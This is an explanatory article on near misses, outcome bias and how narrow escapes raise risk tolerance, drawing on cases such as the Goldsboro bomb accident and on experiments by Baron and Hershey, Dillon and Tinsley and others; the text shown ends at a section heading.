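# Near misses, outcome bias and rising risk tolerance after narrow escapes

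## What are near misses and outcome bias?

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of causing harm but did not, largely because of luck. Airlines, hospitals and chemical plants collect reports of near misses because they can expose a weakness before it causes harm. But someone who escapes harm by luck may instead conclude that the danger was smaller than it had seemed, and take a bigger risk next time. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk and decision making at Georgetown University, have published much of the research on this reaction. Their work builds on earlier psychological research on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time.

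In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. According to Global News, one of them behaved much as it would have over a target, with its parachute opening and its trigger mechanisms engaging. Parker Jones of Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, later analyzed the accident. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One had no effect in the air and the aircraft's breakup disabled two more, leaving what Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". He wrote that if the switch had shorted, the result could have been "bad news — in spades".

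An officer in charge of the bombers could take this as good news, because engineers fit several safeguards expecting some to fail, and the last one held. Jones instead concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert, the round-the-clock patrols that kept armed bombers in the air. He wrote that in 1969, after the patrols had ended. They had continued for seven years after the accident. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, the Pentagon ended them only after further crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. That delay is weak evidence that officials found Goldsboro reassuring, since they also had strategic reasons to keep flying.

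Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that every near miss is open to interpretation in this way. She calls it a resilient near miss when people see a disaster that did not happen, and a vulnerable near miss when they see a disaster that almost happened. The label depends on how people see or describe the event, so either can apply to Goldsboro.

### Where luck comes in

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events "in which chance played a role in averting failure". In *Close encounters*, Dillon adds that the person must have had a non-trivial expectation of disaster. Her examples are a house that a random pattern of trees shields from a mudslide and a hurricane that weakens just before it hits a city. Without some such threshold, almost any uneventful car journey would count as a near miss, because it would have ended badly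 if enough had gone differently. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a committee defines a near miss as an almost complete sequence of events that one more event would have turned into an accident.

Whether an event counts as a near miss also depends on which harm one has in mind. In 2009 an oil well at Montara, in the Timor Sea off Australia, blew out. Hayes (2012) reports that everyone got away without significant injury, but oil and gas flowed for 75 days. Montara was therefore an accident as a spill but a near miss as a threat to the crew's lives. The crew may have escaped something like the Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed eleven people in the Gulf of Mexico eight months later. Hoffman and Wilkinson, in *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention*, call the two blowouts "eerily similar" in their technical causes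 and attribute the difference in consequences to chance.

Averting an accident by skill, or with a safeguard that works as designed, is different from escaping one by luck. A pilot who sees another aircraft converging and turns away can probably do so again, but one who never sees it and happens to pass fifty feet below can't count on missing it next time. Official definitions often include both kinds of escape. The definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", as quoted in a Georgetown University news story. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) argues for analyzing near misses in hospitals partly to learn how people recover from dangerous situations, which involves skill and good design as much as luck.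 A broad definition suits a reporting system, since few people would file reports if they first had to work out how much of the escape was luck. It suits research on near-miss bias less well, because a person who feels safer after seeing a safeguard work may be right.

Real cases mix luck with protection. The last switch at Goldsboro was a safeguard, and it worked, but Jones's complaint was that nobody should rely on it to work again. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer writing for Engineers Ireland, describes a less clear example. Acceleration problems accounted for under 10% of complaints about Toyota's Camry in 2000 and almost 50% in 2009, and Brady, following Tinsley and her colleagues, treats each of these complaints as a near miss. Some of the drivers presumably avoided a crash because the road ahead was empty and others because they braked well, but a count of complaints can't separate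 the two groups.

### False alarms and narrowly missed wins

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by a harmful event. In the clearest cases, there is no hazard, as when a missile alert went out across Hawaii on January 13, 2018. The people who took cover were frightened, but they did not have a near miss, because no missile was coming.

Storms are harder to classify because definitions of "near miss" differ. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, reserves the term for events that arrive without a warning, so a forecast hurricane that turns away counts as a false alarm. Under Dillon's definition, the same hurricane is a near miss if it could have struck. In 1996, for example, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon's definition has the advantage of depending on the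 hazard instead of the warning, and it fits fairly well with Mackie's own view of warnings. She argues that a sound warning is not wrong just because the danger passed, in the same way that fire insurance is not a waste just because the house did not burn.

In gambling, a "near miss" is a loss that was almost a win, such as when a slot machine stops one symbol short of the jackpot, which is close to the opposite of the safety sense. Wu, van Dijk and Clark (2014), in *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling*, call this a "near-win" and use "near-loss" for a narrow escape from a large loss. On a wheel of fortune, the pointer might stop one segment away from the top prize or one segment away from the heaviest penalty, and in both cases the player's money stays the same. Players tend to feel regret after a near-win, because they think of the better outcome, and relief after a near-loss, because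 they think of the worse one. Only the near-loss resembles a near miss in the safety sense, so findings about why slot-machine players keep playing do not carry over.

### Latent errors and enabling conditions

Luck plays a large part because accidents in well-protected systems usually need several things to go wrong together. Suppose gas escapes from an oil well on a day when nobody is welding nearby, so it disperses and work goes on. The fault that let the gas out is a latent error, a flaw already present in the system that causes harm only when other conditions are also present. A welder's spark would have been the enabling condition, a circumstance that turns a latent error into an accident and is often a matter of chance. The leak is just as bad without a welder nearby, so the lack of an accident that day is no evidence that the well is safe.

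In November 2012, welding near an oil tank on a platform in the Gulf of Mexico ignited hydrocarbon vapors, and the explosion killed three workers. The American offshore regulator, BSEE (2013), traced the ignition to several decisions by the operator and its contractors, including a failure to comply with welding rules. Chance played a smaller part in this ignition than in the imagined case.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) compared latent failures to pathogens that a body carries without falling ill until some outside stress combines with them. One of his cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Its overworked crew, under pressure to keep a tight schedule, sailed with the bow doors open, and an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had left the ship trimmed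 nose-down. Reason argued that in such disasters each factor is necessary and none is enough alone. An organization can therefore have most of these factors in place for years without an accident.

Reason argues that nobody can foresee every trigger, but people who know a system well can find its latent failures in advance. They would mostly need to look beyond the operators. He cites an analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants, in which operators had initiated only about 8% of 387 root causes, while most lay in maintenance or management decisions. A near miss reveals one of these latent failures. Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, and perhaps most, man-made disasters. That claim covers only near misses that came before disasters, so it leaves open how many are never followed by one.

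### Outcome bias

Decision analysts take it as basic that a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one well. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, state the principle that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to the quality of that decision. In one of their cases, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Even if only the survivors gain the five years, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation, against 10 without it. These figures are the same whether he recovers or dies from the operation. Anyone who knows the odds and thinks better of the physician's decision because the man recovered is showing outcome bias.

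Outcomes can still be informative when an outsider does not know what the decision maker knew. A bad result is then a reasonable hint that the odds were poor, which is one reason governments hold inquiries into crashes. Results can also teach people about the next decision of the same kind. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who does not know how many cards in a deck are red learns a little from every draw, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing. Outcome bias also differs from hindsight bias, in which knowing the result changes people's view of what the odds had been. People can show outcome bias even when they have the odds in writing.

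Someone judging a near miss knows that the result was good but may also have evidence of how close it came to being bad. Rating the event as a plain success gives too much weight to the result and ignores evidence of a flaw. Near-miss bias means treating a near miss as a success in this way, and so accepting more risk afterwards.

### Felt danger, stated odds and shifting standards

Statistical risk is the calculated or stated probability of harm, such as a forecaster's 30% chance that a hurricane will damage houses on a given street. Perceived risk is how dangerous the situation feels. A householder whose roof survived the last storm may quote the 30% correctly and still feel calmer about it than the newcomer next door. Dillon and Tinsley propose that near misses mainly affect this feeling, so that people feel safer without necessarily lowering the probability they would state. If this is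 right, repeating the official figure to the householder will change little, because the householder already accepts it.

Normalization of deviance is slower and usually involves a whole group. People gradually come to accept as normal a departure from the standard that has not yet caused harm. Suppose a plant's rules limit the pressure in a vessel to 100 bar. In one busy week the operators run it at 105 and nothing happens. A year later everyone runs it at 105, and a manager is asking about 110. NASA's growing tolerance of debris strikes on the space shuttle is a well-known real case. In Engineers Ireland, Brady advises people to focus on the deviation itself, the measured gap between expected and actual performance. Colleagues can argue over whether something was a "small" failure, but they will have trouble disputing a gauge reading of 105.

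### A claim about judgment and a claim about behavior

Near-miss bias combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first, about judgment, is that people rate a decision that ended in a near miss much like one that ended in an ordinary success. The second, about behavior, is that people who know of a near miss then take more risk than people who do not. Dillon and Tinsley link the two claims: managers count the near miss as a success, which makes them feel safer, so they choose the riskier option next time.

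Outcome bias after a near miss does not always lead to more risk-taking. Suppose a review board praises a project manager whose spacecraft survived only by luck. The board has misjudged the decision, but nobody need take more risk than before if the agency's rules fix the safety margins for the next flight, or if the board members privately found the episode alarming. The members can also praise the manager without risking their own safety, because they will not be aboard.

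People can also come to accept more risk after a near miss without mistaking a lucky decision for a good one. A woman who ignored an evacuation order, and whose street the hurricane then spared, may firmly say that staying was stupid. But when the next order comes, for a storm she would once have fled, she stays again because she is less afraid than she used to be. Her neighbor moved to the coast without knowing how often storms do damage there, and has since watched several pass harmlessly. Those storms may give him good reason to lower his estimate of the danger, and he too now accepts more risk.

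## Do people rate a lucky escape as a success?

Researchers test the claim about judgment by asking people to rate a decision from a description that varies only the result and keeps what the decision maker knew the same. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments of this kind to test whether luck alone changes what people think of a decision. None included a near miss, but later studies of near misses use much the same design.

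### Surgery and gambles

In the first experiment, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decisions in 15 medical cases, including the bypass operation with its 8% death rate. Ratings ran from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (so clearly correct that the opposite decision would be inexcusable). Most of the cases came in pairs that differed only in the result and were placed well apart in the list. Students rated the decision to operate 0.85 on average when the bypass patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two the same in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

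The students may have suspected that a physician would know things a short description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, and told the 40 participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every result. In one gamble, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. When he took the safe $200 instead, they rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

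After the first experiment, the researchers asked eight of the students whether they ought to take outcomes into account. One was unsure and seven said no, even though those seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

One possible reason is that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking people how important each argument was. People's answers varied with the outcome when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Attention can therefore explain only part of the effect.

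### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to reliably estimate the size of an effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their main predictions in advance and showed each person only one version of the story, so nobody could copy their answer from one version to another.

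The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was wider when the physician had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90). In standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, these two gaps were 1.10 and 0.77, which are large by the usual standards of psychology. The original experiment's gaps were 0.53 and 0.21, but the change in design makes a close comparison unreliable.

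The participants' principles were less like those of the original students. Only 44 people said the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant it definitely should. Some may have taken "the outcome" to include the odds of dying, which certainly should count. If they didn't, most openly accepted a principle that Baron and Hershey's students had rejected. The 44 people who said the outcome should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), though that is a small group.

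Neither version of the bypass experiment included people who rated the decision without learning the result, so it's unclear from these experiments whether a good result raised the ratings, a bad result lowered them, or both.

### Chris and the spacecraft

Dillon and Tinsley added a near miss to the design. Their participants, who were students, NASA employees and contractors, read about a fictional project manager named Chris. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe the story in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, an article in the Harvard Business Review in 2011. Chris is in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, he skips the investigation of a possible design flaw and does without a peer review. Each participant then read one of three endings:

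- The spacecraft launches and sends back its data without trouble.
- The flaw causes a problem soon after launch, but the sun happens to be aligned with the craft in a way that lets it keep transmitting.
- The flaw causes a problem, the sun happens to be badly aligned, and the craft stops transmitting and never recovers.

Participants gave Chris similar ratings for decision making and leadership after the near miss, when the sun had prevented a failure, and after the trouble-free mission. Both sets of ratings differed significantly from those for the failure. In a summary for managers in *Management Insights*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) add that participants thought Chris more deserving of promotion after the near miss than after the failure.

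NASA employees and contractors showed the same pattern as the students, even though people who work on spacecraft might be expected to mark down a manager who skipped a peer review and whose mission was saved by the position of the sun. Similar ratings do not rule out a small penalty for the near miss, but any penalty was much less obvious than the one for losing the craft.

Participants also praised the mission itself about equally in the two cases, which is easier to defend because a mission that returns its data has achieved its purpose. The ratings of Chris's decision making are better evidence of outcome bias, since he made the same decisions every time.

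### Could the result be evidence of skill?

There is a reasonable case for judging Chris by his results. He may have had good reasons, which the story leaves out, for thinking the flaw was harmless, and a good outcome would then be some evidence of good judgment. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this inference by stating the odds. A story about a possible design flaw leaves more room for it than one about a roulette wheel, where the odds are known.

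But the defense does not justify what the participants did. Suppose half of all managers are good at telling which flaws they can safely ignore, and half are poor at it. The flaws they ignore cause trouble on 10% of the good judges' missions and 40% of the poor judges' missions. When there is trouble, the sun saves the spacecraft half the time, whoever is in charge. These invented figures give the following results:

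| Ending | How often it happens to good judges | How often it happens to poor judges | Chance that the manager is a good judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trouble | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Near miss | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Failure | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Someone who reasons this way should think less of Chris after a failure than after a trouble-free flight. They should rate him the same after the near miss as after the failure, because the flaw caused trouble in both cases and the position of the sun has nothing to do with his judgment. Other figures would change the percentages, but those for the near miss and the failure would still be equal as long as good and poor judges are equally likely to be lucky with the sun's position.

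A stricter judge might ignore results and give Chris the same rating in all three cases. On that view, people are right to rate the near miss like the success but wrong to rate the failure differently. One can reasonably treat all three endings alike, or group the near miss with the failure. It is much harder to justify grouping the near miss with the success and marking down only the failure.

This argument would not apply to participants who gave Chris some credit for the sun's alignment, perhaps because they assumed that his team had planned for it. Some people treat luck as a personal quality. One of Baron and Hershey's participants wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". But the alignment in the spacecraft story is a matter of chance, so crediting Chris for it would also confuse luck with skill.

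### Pilots judging other pilots

Pilots who navigate by sight must judge whether the weather is good enough to fly, and flights into worsening weather are a significant cause of deaths in private and other small-scale flying. Walmsley and Gilbey (2016), in *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked pilots to rate other pilots' decisions about whether to fly. The information available before takeoff was always the same, but some flights were uneventful and others ended in a crash. According to the British Psychological Society, participants tended to rate the decisions much more harshly after a crash.

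*Alternative Facts in cognitive biases in visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017) harshly criticizes that 2016 paper for interpreting significance tests blindly, and raises the question of retraction. This is a reason to be careful about the effect sizes the 2016 paper reports. But the case for outcome bias does not depend on them, because the bypass replication found a large effect in a much more careful test.

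*Understanding the past* (Walmsley and Gilbey, 2019), a later study closer to the case of Chris, compared pilots' reactions to uneventful flights, crashes and close calls, its term for near misses. The 142 participants rated the decision-making ability of the pilot in the story and the risk that pilot had taken. They rated close calls much like uneventful flights. This is useful support for Dillon and Tinsley because it comes from different researchers and a different kind of risk. In an interview with PsyPost, Walmsley warned against applying the findings to all pilots, since most participants flew smaller aircraft and had limited experience.

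Experience may not help much, at least with ordinary outcome bias. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, reports on a newer study in which experienced pilots also judged decisions more harshly after a poor result. *Useful research on hidden biases in the cockpit*, by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, describes some of the scenarios from what appears to be the same study. In one, a crew lands in freezing rain without a report on braking conditions on the runway, and either stops safely or runs off the end. In another, the crew continues an approach although the weather radar shows heavy rain ahead, and either lands safely or meets a downdraft and has to make an emergency escape maneuver.

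The downdraft counts as the bad result in that scenario, even though the crew may well escape unharmed. Participants gave lower ratings for bad results overall, and if that holds for this scenario, pilots do not give full credit for every escape. A downdraft that forces a crew to abandon a landing is frightening, unlike a lucky angle of the sun. The crew also gets out of it by flying well, so the escape is not pure luck.

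Walmsley and Gilbey worry that a pilot who flies in unwise weather and gets away with it will come to see the decision as wise, and will discount the risk more and more. But their participants judged other people's decisions, and Baron and Hershey didn't test how people judge their own either. In the newer study, participants also said how likely they would be to make the same decision, and they were more willing when it had turned out well. They were still only answering a questionnaire, as were the participants in another Dillon and Tinsley experiment, who decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm.

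### Do lucky risk-takers get promoted?

If people think that Chris deserves promotion after a near miss, organizations may promote managers who take bad risks and get lucky. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organizations do not hold such managers accountable, and so lose a chance to learn. Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment makes it more plausible that such ratings would affect promotions, because participants predicted a physician's future competence and did not just judge one past decision. The instructions made clear that the physician only made the decision and that other people performed the procedure. A good result still raised the prediction slightly, by an average of 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, even though the researchers had excluded everyone who thought that results should count.

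In the fifth experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a classmate make decisions for them. The classmate chose between two decks of cards, and a red card won $20 for both students. One deck was half red and the other was an unknown mixture. In every version the classmate tried each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less. The rest, more than half the class, did not change their minds. Some of these students therefore gave more authority to a classmate who had only been lucky, which is a small version of an employer promoting someone for a lucky result.

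A real promotion is usually a choice between candidates, but the Chris study does not compare Chris with a careful manager who delays the launch to investigate the flaw. Chris cuts the same corners in all three endings. If both managers' spacecraft worked, participants might still prefer the careful one. Lucky risk-takers will get ahead of careful colleagues only if taking the risk also brings a visible advantage, such as an earlier launch or a reputation for boldness.

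In *Bold or reckless?*, Fisk and Overton (2020) did make such a comparison. They asked 322 Americans, recruited online, to read about two employees who each had a chance to take a risk at work, such as leading a new initiative. One accepted and the other declined. Participants then divided 100 percentage points between the two to show who was more likely to be promoted. A risk-taker who succeeded received 79 points on average. One who failed received 55.7, still slightly more than the cautious colleague, although participants also thought the failed risk-taker was a little more likely to lose the job. In the scenario closest to Chris's job, leading an initiative, the risk-taker received 81 points for promotion after success and 51.6 after failure.

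Participants expected luck to matter, but they also expected employers to reward people simply for taking a chance. In a second experiment, Fisk and Overton traced this mainly to the impression that risk-takers are more active and less indecisive. That fits the worry about promotion fairly well. But people in American offices tend to admire someone who volunteers to lead something, and they may not feel the same about someone who skips a safety check. The participants were also predicting what an imaginary company would do, with nothing at stake for themselves.

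There is some indirect evidence from real decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, found that companies pay their chief executives more when profits rise for reasons outside the executives' control, such as a change in the price of oil. Better-governed companies did this less. A narrow win in basketball is closer to a near miss, because the team could easily have lost. Aiyer and colleagues report that Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it.

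In these studies, experienced people with real money or games at stake responded to luck as if it were performance. But the studies concern pay and tactics, and a chief executive who benefits from a high oil price has not necessarily taken a bad risk. A direct test would need personnel records to see whether managers whose projects survived by luck were promoted faster than those who had delayed a launch to fix the fault.

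## Does knowing of an earlier escape make people take more risk?

To test whether knowing of an earlier escape affects behavior, Dillon and Tinsley put people in charge of a simulated Mars rover. Participants had to decide whether to drive on despite a forecast storm. Some of them knew that the rover had already come through similar storms.

### The Mars rover

Participants entered the rover's operations for each day on a main screen with buttons for calling up information. They learned of a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm and a 40% chance that such a storm would cause catastrophic wheel failure. Half of them also read that the rover had survived earlier storms. According to the screenshots that Dillon and Tinsley published with their paper, the comparison group saw the same page of failure data without its last paragraph.

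In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen report that about three quarters of the people who knew of the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of those who did not know of them. Yet both groups stated the same 40% risk of wheel failure. Even with only 16 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in a thousand experiments.

The students who took part also saw a description of their payoffs and some estimates of wheel damage. On the stated odds, a rover that drove on had a 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% chance of losing its wheels to the storm and a 62% chance of getting through. For someone who cared only about the average payoff, driving made sense if the gain from driving was more than 0.38 / 0.62, or about 61%, of the loss from wheel failure. The paragraph about earlier storms doesn't change this calculation as long as people accept the 40%. The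 paragraph did change people's choices, and by this standard most people in one of the two groups chose badly, but the difference between the groups isn't enough to tell which.

Dillon and Tinsley attribute the change to a fall in perceived risk rather than statistical risk. In a set of studies on this choice, they explored other explanations. One was Bayesian updating, or revising a probability in light of new evidence. A participant might reason that wheels that have survived several storms must be tougher than the engineers think. Someone who reasoned this way, rightly or not, should put the risk of failure below 40%.

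Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people's feeling of risk and their probability estimate come from different kinds of thinking. Associative thinking links a situation to memories and impressions, so a sandstorm brings to mind a rover that came through the last one intact. Rule-based thinking uses figures and logic. A story about safe passages could therefore change people's associations without changing their calculations.

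Participants had just read the 40% figure, so their matching answers do not prove that they believed it applied to their own rover. Some may have privately expected better odds but answered 40% because it seemed to be the correct answer.

The extra paragraph may also have worked as a precedent. People who read it learned that the rover had driven in storms before, which could make driving look like normal practice on this mission. A new employee often does what the last person did without feeling safer. Testing a version that mentioned the earlier drives but not how they ended would help separate the effect of precedent from that of reassurance.

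### Flood insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, ran two studies of hazards that people face at home. Both studies included members of the general public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters. In one, participants decided how much flood insurance to buy, and some had already experienced a near miss with flood damage. In the other, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and some had previously escaped disaster by chance.

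Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that people who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. Those who had experienced a near miss were also less willing to evacuate, and they saw less risk even though the information they had indicated a high risk.

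Both results held for the experts as well as the public, which rules out the simplest remedy, teaching people more about probability. Risk analysts already know that a lucky year does not lower the chance of a flood next year. However, although both groups shifted in the same direction, the experts may have shifted less.

In the rover scenario, participants might have driven on because they felt a duty to complete the mission. That explanation also doesn't fit the insurance study, since nobody has a duty to go without flood insurance. Buying less insurance saves money, but people who had a near miss had no more reason to want the saving than people who had not. The most natural explanation is that they thought they needed less protection, although they were answering a researcher's questions, not buying a real policy.

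Dillon's explanation goes a little further than the one for the rover. She said people may admit that an escape depended on chance, yet come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing". That sounds like a change in what people expect to happen as well as in how they feel about it. Perceived risk is harder to separate from statistical risk for a householder than for a rover operator with a percentage on the screen.

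ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011) suggested, based on the research, that people deciding whether to evacuate might be smart not to look into how often earlier hurricanes had done no damage. This advice could only help newcomers, since long-term residents already know. Dillon and colleagues instead suggested that people may need to learn explicitly to counteract their gut feelings. They added that the story told alongside the official figures also matters, because people with different experiences will interpret the same figures differently.

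### Lucky guesses

A rover that has survived several storms may have tough wheels, and a house that stayed dry may stand on slightly higher ground, but guessing a fair coin toss correctly is no evidence that the next guess will be right. Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025), in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, report five experiments with more than 12,000 people. In most versions, participants guessed the results of five coin tosses. Chance alone decided how well they did, so about one in 32 got all five right and about one in 32 got none.

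In three of the experiments, participants then placed a single bet on their next five guesses. They chose a minimum number of correct guesses and received nothing if they fell short. Two experiments used a virtual coin and paid in dollars. The third used a real coin and paid in points that people could exchange for prizes. The chances and average values below are based on the dollar payments.

| Bet on the next five guesses | Payment | Chance of winning | Average value |
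|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0 correct | $0.25 | 100% | $0.25 |
| At least 1 correct | $0.50 | 97% | $0.48 |
| At least 2 correct | $1.00 | 81% | $0.81 |
| At least 3 correct | $2.00 | 50% | $1.00 |
| At least 4 correct | $4.00 | 19% | $0.75 |
| All 5 correct | $8.00 | 3% | $0.25 |

The bet on at least three correct guesses has the highest average value, regardless of how the earlier guesses turned out. But participants bet higher after doing well. Each extra correct guess raised the average bet by 0.10 to 0.17 of a row in this table. At that rate, people who got all five right bet 0.5 to 0.85 of a row higher than people who got none.

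That effect is modest compared with the rover result, given that it compares the luckiest people with the unluckiest. It came more from unlucky people betting too low than from lucky people betting too high. Near-miss bias concerns only people who had good luck, so the coin experiments support it less strongly than the overall trend suggests.

In another of the experiments, participants could either play the whole game again for up to $6.25 or take a dollar for certain. Luck made no difference to which they chose. The game was worth only about 49 cents on average, so a small rise in confidence may not have been enough to make anyone give up the dollar.

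Roberts and colleagues also asked people how many of 20 further tosses they would guess correctly. The right answer is 10 for everyone, but people's answers rose by 0.67 to 1.20 for each correct guess they had already made. Their stated expectations changed with their luck, while the rover participants repeated the 40% shown on the screen. The coin players had no such number to copy and had to predict their own results. If someone had asked the rover participants how many of 20 such rovers they expected to lose, the two groups might have given different answers.

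Three experiments included a short quiz on how well people understood probability. In two of them, luck had less effect on the predictions of people who scored higher, but it affected their bets about as much as anyone else's. This fits the finding about risk experts and flood insurance, and it gives some support to the idea that knowledge corrects people's estimates more easily than the risks they take.

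Coin players who guessed well tended to give themselves more credit for skill, and those who did so also rated their ability to predict future tosses higher. Their ratings of how much luck had mattered were hardly related to how they rated that ability. In one experiment, lucky guessers were also more confident that their written advice would help somebody else predict coin tosses.

People expected their good luck to continue even without feeling skillful. Some participants made no guesses and just flipped a virtual coin that paid them for heads. For each extra head they had flipped, they expected 0.87 more heads in another 20 flips. Their position was much like that of a householder who has taken no precautions against hurricanes and has seen a few miss.

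### Near-losses on a wheel of fortune

The coin players had been lucky, but they had not narrowly escaped anything. A near-loss, in which a wheel of fortune stops next to a heavy penalty, better imitates a near miss. In 2014, Wu and colleagues had 45 Cambridge students bet between 10p and 90p on each of 120 spins. Landing on the worst segment cost ten times the bet. The researchers predicted that players who had narrowly missed it would feel lucky and therefore bet more.

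As predicted, players felt luckier after a near-loss, but contrary to the prediction, this did not make them take more risk. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their luck at 5.24 after a near-loss and 4.95 after an ordinary miss, when the wheel stopped well away from both prize and penalty. The rise was larger among people who believed more strongly in luck. Players raised their next bet by about 0.8p after a near-loss and 0.9p after an ordinary miss.

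Wu, van Dijk and colleagues (2017), in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, tested this again with a spinner that could stop just before the penalty segment or pass through it and stop just after. In experiments with 51 Cambridge students and 104 Chinese students, near-losses again felt luckier than ordinary misses, and again did not lead to higher bets overall. But players felt luckier, and then bet about 5p or 6p more, when the spinner had passed through the penalty than when it had stopped short. When the researchers hid the spin and showed only the final position, the difference faded.

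The rover in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment had also passed through danger safely. That kind of escape may encourage risk-taking more than a storm that turns away before it arrives. The wheel result is weak evidence for this, because the extra few pence are a comparison with the other kind of near-loss, not with an ordinary miss.

Narrow wins gave a similar result. When the spinner stopped just before leaving the winning segment, players felt luckier than after a clear win, but they still cut their next bet, as they did after wins of all kinds. The Cambridge students cut it less after narrow wins than after clear ones, but that difference did not appear in the second experiment.

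Wohl and Enzle (2003) had found the effect the Cambridge researchers were looking for. As Wu and colleagues describe it, people in that experiment felt luckier after a near-loss and then bet more. Each person saw one spin and then bet on a separate gamble, whereas players in the Cambridge study bet on the same wheel dozens of times in a row. Wu and colleagues think this repetition encouraged the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck must soon turn, and so led players to lower their bets after a win.

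This need not contradict the coin experiments, in which people expected good luck to last, because Roberts and colleagues saw both tendencies in the same task. People tended to expect a change from one toss to the next, but over a longer series they expected their overall success rate to continue. A bet on the next spin would reflect the first tendency, while a decision about whether to buy insurance for the coming year seems more likely to reflect the second. If so, the wheel results are a poor guide to how people respond to storms, which come far apart.

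### From escape to feeling to choice

Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that an escape makes people feel safer, and feeling safer leads them to make a riskier choice. In the rover experiment, the groups differed in whether they read the paragraph, so apart from the question of precedent, we can be confident that the paragraph affected the choice. Dillon and Tinsley also report that people who read it perceived less risk. But it is an inference that this feeling caused the choice, because the experiment varied what people read, not how safe they felt. Someone who has decided to drive on also has a motive to say that it does not seem very dangerous.

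The flood and hurricane studies mainly provide evidence about people's choices. Dillon carefully described the decisions of people with a past escape as "consistent with a perception that the situation is less risky". The same decisions would also fit other perceptions, such as a person thinking that the danger is unchanged but having more confidence in their ability to cope with a flood.

The coin experiments give strong evidence that luck affected choices, since chance decided who was lucky and the bets came straight afterwards. They give weaker evidence about whether confidence explains that effect. In the three experiments with bets for money or points, participants rated their ability only after they had placed the bet and seen five more tosses. Roberts and colleagues chose this order so that the questions would not influence the bets, but it meant that they did not measure confidence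 when participants placed their bets.

The wheel experiments took the measurements in the right order: a spin, a rating, then another bet. The ratings changed but, on the whole, the bets did not. This is not strong evidence against the chain, because the players rated how lucky they felt, not how safe. A person who feels lucky to have missed a penalty knows that it was close. On Dillon and Tinsley's account, the people who drove the rover into the storm did not know they had come close before, because they had counted the earlier storms as successes.

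## Which descriptions of a near miss make people more careful?

If people drove the rover into the storm because they saw its earlier escapes as successes, describing those escapes differently might have stopped them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* by comparing resilient near misses (disasters that did not happen) with vulnerable ones (disasters that almost happened).

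### A hurricane, a cruise and an oil well

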